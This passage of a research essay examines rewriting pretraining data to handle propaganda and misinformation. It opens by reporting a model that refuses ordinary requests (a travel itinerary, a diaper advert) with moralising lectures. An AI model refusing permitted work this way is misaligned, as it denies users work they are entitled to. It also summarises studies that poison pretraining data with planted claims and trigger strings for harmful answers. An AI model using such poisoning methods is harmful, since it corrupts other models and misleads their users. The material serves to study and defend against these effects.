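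In one example, a user asked for a Japan travel itinerary in Shakespearean style, without commas. The model refused and recommended planning the trip in a more "culturally appropriate" way. In another, it refused to write a diaper advertisement because it couldn't promote products, especially children's products, and added that advertising should follow ethical guidelines.

These refusals sound like the moral lessons, but the rewriting may not have caused them. The two models had different post-training data, and the safety model had trained on six times as much text, which may be why people-pleasing measures such as the preference score favoured it. Sam and colleagues' comparison was better controlled because every model had the same post-training. In that comparison, an earlier start slightly reduced refusals under ordinary decoding. Rewritten data therefore doesn't seem to cause over-refusal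 by itself, but it could still encourage lecturing, which neither group counted.

### One voice in place of many

Rewriting also affects variety, because a single model restates the work of many authors. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compares human and model-written text for fine-tuning. On a measure of how little texts overlap in wording, human text scored 89.15 and synthetic text 79.60. The gap in variety of meaning was much smaller, at 0.9713 against 0.9507. Vocabulary also grew much faster in the human collection as more text was added. Larger models did not produce significantly more varied wording than small ones, so a bigger rewriter might not solve the problem.

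Those texts were responses written for fine-tuning, not rewrites of web pages. A rewriter starts from a different page each time, which should keep the content more varied. Its phrasing would still be repetitive, and SafeWeb's instructions add to the repetition by requiring a warning around every sensitive idea.

Mixing in original text limits the damage from training on rewritten text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a study of more than 1,000 models with up to three billion parameters, training on rephrased text alone was no faster than training on natural web text. Textbook-style synthetic text alone produced notably higher loss on held-out text. The best share of rephrased text in a mixture settled at around 30%.

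In a 600-billion-token training run that uses each SafeWeb token once, SafeWeb makes up about a sixth of the data, well below that share. But lessons for children may behave more like textbooks than like plain rephrasing, and the rest of Maini and colleagues' corpus already contained synthetic textbooks. Niklaus and colleagues found that varied output mattered more than consistent formatting, which supports using many formats. However, different formats, such as a podcast and a parent talking, can still sound much alike when the same model writes both for a twelve-year-old.

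### The rewriter's opinions

Critical rewriting replaces the author's opinions with the rewriter's. Even a brief mention of political or religious beliefs qualifies a page for rewriting. The instructions then describe the topic as very sensitive and require the rewriter to explain why certain ideas are dangerous. They don't define "propaganda-like" content or cover cases where informed people disagree, so Llama 3.1 8B has to decide both.

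Maini and colleagues had evidence that this model was a poor judge. The Llama models they tried as safety scorers often gave a 4 or 5 to pages that human reviewers had scored 0. Llama 3.1 8B gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure, apparently because the article opened with a joke about the sun. They chose a different model for the scoring but kept Llama 3.1 8B for the rewriting, which also requires judgement. Niklaus and colleagues found little benefit from rewriters with more than about one billion parameters, but they measured benchmark scores, and a small model may rewrite well enough to produce good scores without being fair about politics.

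Critical framing can become advocacy even when each criticism is correct. Suppose two campaigners write about the Lorvan water levy. One warns that the dam will collapse without the money, and the other warns that officials will steal it. Both appeal to fear. If the rewriter points out the appeal to fear only in the second text, it makes no false statement, but the corpus now favours the levy. This is manipulation by selection, like the list of forty crimes, except that the rewriter does the selecting. The trained model can't detect the imbalance by comparing the original texts, because the rewrites have replaced them.

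The scale of the rewriting makes this more worrying. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it publishes a lot and repeats its key phrases. A rewriter that produces 100 billion tokens from twelve sets of instructions could easily do both.

#### What a defender can reply

Every way of handling manipulative text involves political judgement. Deleting one campaigner's pages slants the corpus, and so does leaving the better-funded campaign untouched. Rewriting at least produces text that outsiders can examine. Maini and colleagues have published all three datasets, so a critic could check which political positions attract warnings. This is a good answer to the charge of secrecy but a less convincing one to the charge of bias, because rewriting, unlike deletion, adds an argument to the corpus as well as removing one.

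The objection is also much weaker for some subjects than for others. Maini and colleagues want a model to learn about the Holocaust together with its tragic consequences. Few people would call that advocacy, and a rewriter that presented Holocaust denial as one side of an open debate would mislead readers. The difficult cases are live policy disputes, where the evidence is incomplete or people want different things.

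For those cases, a developer could restrict criticism to what anyone can see on the page, as in the critical version of the leaflet shown earlier. The rewriter then wouldn't have to decide whether the levy is a good idea. This seems to be the best reply, provided that the rewriter applies the same standard to everyone. A developer could test that by writing matched pairs of pages with the political sides swapped and comparing the rewriter's criticisms of each. Maini and colleagues don't describe such a test.

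### Revising text by stated principles

An earlier proposal would make the rewriter's standards explicit. *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, a blog post written as the final project for a course on AI alignment, describes a method with three steps:

1. The developer states which behaviours are undesirable, and a language model scores each text from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to show them.
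2. The developer may delete texts that score above a high threshold.
3. A language model revises texts that score between a lower threshold and the high one, keeping their overall meaning.

In the post's worked example, the model deletes the most deceptive texts and revises moderately deceptive ones to promote honesty and transparency. The post's author estimates that processing the data would cost about 4.3% as much as training a model like GPT-3. The author built a simple version of the scoring and revision but did not train a model on the results, so the proposal includes no evidence about effects on honesty or style.

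Stated principles would be better than an undefined word like "propaganda-like". A rule such as "Point out factual accusations that have no source" is specific enough for two people to apply to the same page and compare their answers. Outsiders could also object to the rule before training begins.

But the method would work just as well with bad principles. A government could list "damaging national unity" as an undesirable behaviour and have a model revise articles by the government's critics. The post's author replies that the method is meant to remove harmful capabilities, that fine-tuning can already steer models, and that using the method needs ethical oversight. Those points are fair, but they leave open whose principles a developer should use. Publishing the principles would expose such abuse but wouldn't prevent it.

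The author also accepts that a model trained without deceptive language might become worse at detecting deception. Critical rewriting has an advantage here because it can describe the deception instead of just removing it. An honest revision of the leaflet would contain no false deadline, so a model would learn nothing from it about false deadlines. SafeWeb loses part of this advantage by instructing the rewriter to remove or rephrase propaganda-like wording. A developer could instead allow short quotations inside critical sentences, for example "The writer adds 'before it is too late' but gives no reason for the hurry." That sentence is safe to read alone and still shows the model what the leaflet's author did.

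## Paraphrasing into neutral prose, and what survives it

Neutral rewriting is easier than critical rewriting because the rewriter only has to restate a page without judging it. Developers also have more practice at it, since they already paraphrase web pages in bulk to improve their pretraining data, though usually not to address manipulation.

### Rewriting for quality

The practice goes back to *Rephrasing the Web*, a 2024 paper whose first author, Pratyush Maini, later worked on safety pretraining. A language model paraphrased web pages in a chosen style, such as Wikipedia's, and new models trained on both the originals and the paraphrases.

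Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Recycling the Web*, treated each page as a rough draft. In their method, REWIRE, Llama 3.3 70B identifies the page's purpose, plans a better version and writes it, taking details from the draft "whenever they are useful". A classifier selects the best tenth of the rewrites, and the developer adds these to the best tenth of the original pages. This raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average score on 22 tests by 2.5 points. But REWIRE can also add material that wasn't in the original. It turned one page of gibberish, built around the search phrase "insert excel into onenote", into a clear guide to three ways of doing so. The page explained none of them, so the rewriter must have supplied them.

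In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 0.6 billion parameters to do all the cleaning. The model strips out menus and footers, then keeps the page, cuts a few lines, rewrites it or deletes it. It learned to rewrite pages that a larger model had judged worthless but a classifier had found at least slightly educational. Rewritten pages supply about 11% of the tokens in the final corpus. Without them, a 1.4-billion-parameter model's average score on the same 22 tests fell from 27.3 to 25.2.

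In *DataOrchestra*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut pages into chunks of up to 1,024 tokens. A small model either drops each chunk, leaves it unchanged or sends it to other models that remove lines, repair the text or add explanations. Seven-billion-parameter models trained on the processed text averaged 47.7 over 11 tests, compared with 44.8 for models trained on the raw pages.

ReScraper and DataOrchestra would probably leave the leaflet about the Lorvan dam alone, because it is short, grammatical prose. ReScraper's rules reserve deletion for things like spam, menus, adverts and gibberish, and DataOrchestra repairs text mainly when its formatting is broken. Both would be more likely to rewrite a leaflet that came with broken formatting or a lot of advertising. REWIRE rewrites every page, so it would restate the leaflet.

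### What the prompts keep and drop

ReScraper's rules delete "Pure Promotion", pages that only sell one business's services. They keep descriptions of what a book or product contains, "even if they contain marketing-adjacent language". If a page buries real information in promotion, the model should paraphrase the information and drop the promotion. This is sensible for a page about a software course, but on a page selling a miracle cure, the sales pitch is the reader's best clue to why the author says the cure works.

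ReScraper and DataOrchestra both use a paraphrasing rule from an earlier rewriter called RePro: "Do not add explanations, notes, assumptions, or claims not found in the original text". The rule is meant to stop the rewriter from making things up, but it also discourages the rewriter from attributing claims to their source. The leaflet's text doesn't identify it as a leaflet, so a phrase like "according to an unsigned leaflet" would count as an addition, and the rewriter may be unable to tell where the text came from.

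Some of the cleaning removes evidence that a reader could use to find out who is behind a page. DataOrchestra's instructions classify citation blocks, disclaimers, publication dates and standalone author lines as noise. ReScraper keeps bylines and citations but deletes addresses, phone numbers and copyright notices.

Even light cleaning can favour one side. The prompt for the larger model that taught ReScraper includes seven worked examples from another tool, UltraX. One is a garbled news item about police breaking up a gathering. In the original, citizens fled the scene, and the text contains a stray instruction to delete politically sensitive information. The cleaned version omits the fleeing citizens and makes the instruction part of the news, with a claim that some people tried to spread rumours, "which should be deleted". Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this example breaks their rule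 against rewording. The example probably did little damage, because only 0.43% of the examples in the first stage of ReScraper's training changed or added any words.

### A planted claim after paraphrasing

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how well planted text survives paraphrasing. They inserted several kinds of text into copies of web pages that had passed a set of quality filters. They then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each page a paragraph at a time. They modelled the prompt on the 2024 recipe and requested "high-quality English language as in sentences on Wikipedia".

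| Planted text | Documents | Still there after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that one brand beats another | 300 | 65.3% |
| Answers made of random characters | 257 | 1.2% |
| Questions repeated word for word | 310 | 1.0% |

The paraphraser removed almost everything that looked strange and kept about two-thirds of the claims that looked normal. "Pilots prefer Boeing to Airbus" is a grammatical sentence about a real subject, so a model that has to preserve meaning is likely to keep it. Similarly, the content of answers to harmful requests survived in 70.0% of documents, but the odd string of letters that was supposed to trigger them survived in only 6.7%.

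The brand claims were originally in question-and-answer format. After paraphrasing, 34.3% of the documents kept both the claim and the format, and another 31.0% kept only the claim, so almost half of the surviving claims had lost the format. GPT-4.1 checked the paraphrases only for the claim, so the results don't show how often paraphrases stated the claim as fact and how often they attributed it to someone.

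A different paraphraser might keep more or less of the original text. The claims were about cars, aircraft and vaccines, and a paraphraser might handle an accusation against a government more cautiously.

#### What the untouched text does to a model

Graf and colleagues also trained models from scratch on web text that contained a little planted text in its original wording. They then measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted brand than to the same statement with the two brand names swapped. The table shows the results when planted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens.

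| Parameters | Base model, clean data | Base model, planted text | After post-training, clean data | After post-training, planted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | 73.9% | 56.5% | 63.9% |
| 260 million | 53.3% | 73.0% | 54.8% | 59.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | 71.5% | 51.3% | 54.0% |

The planted text changed the base models at every size. Even when it made up only 0.001% of the tokens, the largest model favoured the promoted brand 63.7% of the time. Post-training, which contained no planted text, removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. When the planted text had no labels marking questions and answers, the effect on the largest model disappeared after post-training.

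This is more reassuring than Waight and colleagues' experiment, in which a slant learned from Chinese state news survived ordinary post-training. But they trained their model on the propaganda last, and they judged full answers instead of comparing probabilities. Comparing probabilities is a narrow test, because a model could assign equal probabilities to two sentences about Boeing and still favour Boeing when asked to plan an airline's fleet.

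Graf and colleagues did not train a model on the paraphrased pages. The 65.3% is therefore only the share of claims that survived paraphrasing, and how those claims would affect a model is unknown.

### The right number in the wrong story

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, studied real posts that made false claims. In January 2020, during severe bushfires in Australia, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police said that 183 people had faced legal action over the fires, including 24 charged over fires they allegedly lit on purpose. The posts got the number wrong and described charges and cautions as arrests for arson.

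Tian and Rizoiu continued the pretraining of a small Qwen model on the posts, on corrected versions of them or on unrelated text. Each model then answered 12 questions about the fires, ten of which didn't mention arson. Claims of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers from the models trained on the false posts, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after the unrelated text. Only seven of those 15 answers gave the false figure of 183 arrests, and others gave 13 or 133, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the false stories.

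To find out which part of the posts led models to learn the story, the researchers wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording separately. They trained three models on each version and asked each model four questions.

| Number in training | Wording in training | Answers that assert arson arrests | Answers that give 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charges | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 | Arrests for arson | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
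| 183 | Charges | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 | Arrests for arson | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The false assertions came from the wording. When the number was correct but the wording was misleading, models wrote that 24 people had been "arrested for arson", and none of their 12 answers described them as charged. The samples are small and concern a single story, but the effect appeared in all three training runs. Two annotators who didn't know which model had written which answer agreed on every arrest label.

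Training on the corrected posts didn't produce accurate models either. Half of their answers gave a wrong number of charges, often 14. Putting the correct legal distinctions in the prompt worked much better. With such prompts, none of the 12 answers from models trained on false posts made the arrest claim.

### Why correcting facts leaves the framing

Framing is the choice of words and emphasis that suggests what a set of facts means. "Charged over alleged deliberately lit fires" leaves open whether the people charged are guilty, while "arrests for arson" suggests that the police have caught the culprits and, in a story about why the state is burning, that arsonists are to blame. The number 24 fits both phrases, so a rewriter that checks only figures would change neither.

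A model can stop repeating a false figure without returning to the truth, because the vague impression the figure created can outlast it. Early in training, the models exposed to the false posts gave the false figure of 183 in 22 of 48 replies about the number of charges, but by the end they gave it in only 3. Tian and Rizoiu also compared each of the 48 replies with two thresholds, 50 and 100, both well above the true count of 24. Of these 96 comparisons, 78 came out wrong early in training and 86 at the end. Some of that rise had nothing to do with the posts, since errors also rose from 55 to 68 after training on unrelated text.

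In another experiment, the researchers trained models on false capital cities and then on the true ones. The corrected models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. The researchers then used a fixed rule to pick the capital from eight cities, based only on the model's yes-or-no answers about groups of cities. The rule was right 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 88.4% for models that had received the same corrective training but had never seen the false capitals. It rarely picked the false capital, so the models' answers seem to have become confused rather than to reflect the falsehood. The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared beside the true ones, as they would in most web data, and the rule was then right 82.7% of the time.

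The arson posts are fairly easy to rewrite because the difference between a charge and an arrest is factual, and a rewriter with the police statement could correct it. Deciding whether to say that Crimea "rejoined" Russia or that Russia annexed it is harder, because one side will reject whichever description the rewriter chooses. The Russian article about the Kerch bridge is already in the style a neutral rewriter aims for, so a paraphrase would barely change it.

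### Removing slant automatically

None of the cleaning prompts above includes an instruction to remove slant, but Pryzant and colleagues trained models to do this in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (2020). They used about 180,000 pairs of sentences from Wikipedia, one from before and one from after an editor had removed biased wording. A typical edit replaces a verb such as "exposed", which implies that an accusation is true, with one such as "described".

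This would help with the leaflet. Changing "They don't want you to know that the dam is cracking" to "The writer says that the dam is cracking" alters the tone and also attributes the claim to the writer instead of treating it as fact. But such a model, like a classifier that reads one sentence at a time, can't detect what an article leaves out. It also learns Wikipedia editors' standard of neutrality, which is reasonable for many subjects but disputed for others.

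Under Wikipedia's neutrality policy, editors should attribute disputed opinions and weigh views by their support in reliable sources. A model prompted to write sentences like Wikipedia's copies the tone without doing either. The result may be less neutral than the openly angry leaflet, because readers, and perhaps models, expect a sentence in that tone to have sources.

### Faithful to what?

Developers usually measure a rewrite by how much of the original it preserves. Nguyen and colleagues turned 1,000 pages and their rewrites into vectors that represent their meaning and computed the cosine similarity of each pair. Wikipedia-style paraphrases were closest to their originals. REWIRE's versions were further away, though still closer than two random pages are to each other. Yu and colleagues used BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by meaning. ReScraper's rewrites averaged 0.89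 out of 1.

Huang and colleagues had a language model check rewritten texts against the originals for lost information and new errors. REWIRE did worst, RePro was safer, and DataOrchestra did best. The comparison is a little unfair to REWIRE, because they ran it with a 4-billion-parameter rewriter instead of Nguyen and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter one. They also note that REWIRE's freer additions seem to help on some knowledge tests, so a developer who chooses a rewriter by benchmark scores might prefer the less faithful one.

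All of these measures share a weakness on manipulative text: they would give a high score to a rewrite that restated every claim in the leaflet as fact, and a lower one to a rewrite that left out the unsupported accusations, because information would be missing. Similarity scores may also barely change when a small but important word is lost. Deleting "alleged" from a sentence about the bushfires hardly changes its vector, but it turns an accusation into a finding of guilt.

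A more useful measure would be the number of claims that lose an attribution or a hedge in the rewrite. A judge model like the one Huang and colleagues used could probably count these by checking who asserts each claim and how confidently, before and after rewriting. Claims like the leaflet's, which had no attribution originally, would need a separate rule that credits the rewriter for adding one.

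### How a neutral rewrite could launder a claim

Neutral rewriting may make a false claim more convincing to a model than the original page would have. This is an inference that nobody has tested directly.

Rewriting keeps many claims and removes the signs of a poor source. One of Nguyen and colleagues' examples is an article about surgery without blood transfusions, written in broken English and interrupted by Serbian search phrases for heart tests in Belgrade. The rewritten version is a fluent essay without the search phrases. It keeps the claim that such surgery saves money and adds that it also reduces the risk of complications. Both claims may be true, but someone who saw only the essay would have much less reason to check them than someone who saw the original.

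A quality filter applied after rewriting can't make up for the loss. Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.179 between the quality scores of original pages and those of their rewrites. About 82% of the rewritten documents they added came from pages that the usual filter would have discarded. They present this as a success, and it is one for honest pages that were badly written, but it also means we can learn almost nothing about the original page from a high score after rewriting.

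The argument also depends on models using those lost signs to decide what to treat as true, and some evidence suggests that they do. Joshi and colleagues argue that models group authors partly by style, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed that a model can learn from tags which definitions to rely on. In Ahdritz and Kleiman's tests, models made more mistakes when a reliable and an unreliable article both looked like news. If style works like a weak tag, rewriting a document in neutral prose replaces its "unreliable" tag with an "encyclopedia" tag.

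Rewriting might also hide repetition. ReScraper's pipeline removes duplicates after rewriting, by comparing runs of 13 words, and the wording of the rewrites is partly random. Two copies of the same leaflet could therefore be rewritten differently enough that both stay in the corpus. This could matter because Slocum and colleagues found that belief in a false claim grew with the number of documents asserting it.

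Other results count against the argument. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, naming a famous source did not deepen a model's belief in a false claim. If naming a source has no effect, style may have none either, although the same study's test of everyday language was inconclusive.

REWIRE also did not make models less truthful overall. Adding its rewrites raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score on one version of TruthfulQA from 36.1% to 40.6%. This is real evidence against a large general harm, but weaker evidence about propaganda, because TruthfulQA covers popular misconceptions, which the 70-billion-parameter rewriter may have corrected while rewriting. It would not have the knowledge to correct a false claim about a local dam.

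Rewriting also removes some claims. If paraphrasing keeps 65.3% of the claims, each surviving claim would have to be about 1.5 times as influential as before for rewriting to do more harm than leaving the pages alone. This assumes that influence grows in proportion to the number of documents, which is a rough approximation.

A fairly small experiment could refute the laundering argument. A researcher would write several thousand leaflets about invented dams and train one model on the originals, another on neutral paraphrases and a third on paraphrases that attribute each claim to a leaflet. All three would get the same number of documents and the same claims, mixed into ordinary web text. The researcher would then ask each model for emergency plans and repair budgets, without mentioning cracks. If the model trained on neutral paraphrases planned for a failing dam no more often than the model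 trained on the original leaflets, the argument would be wrong.
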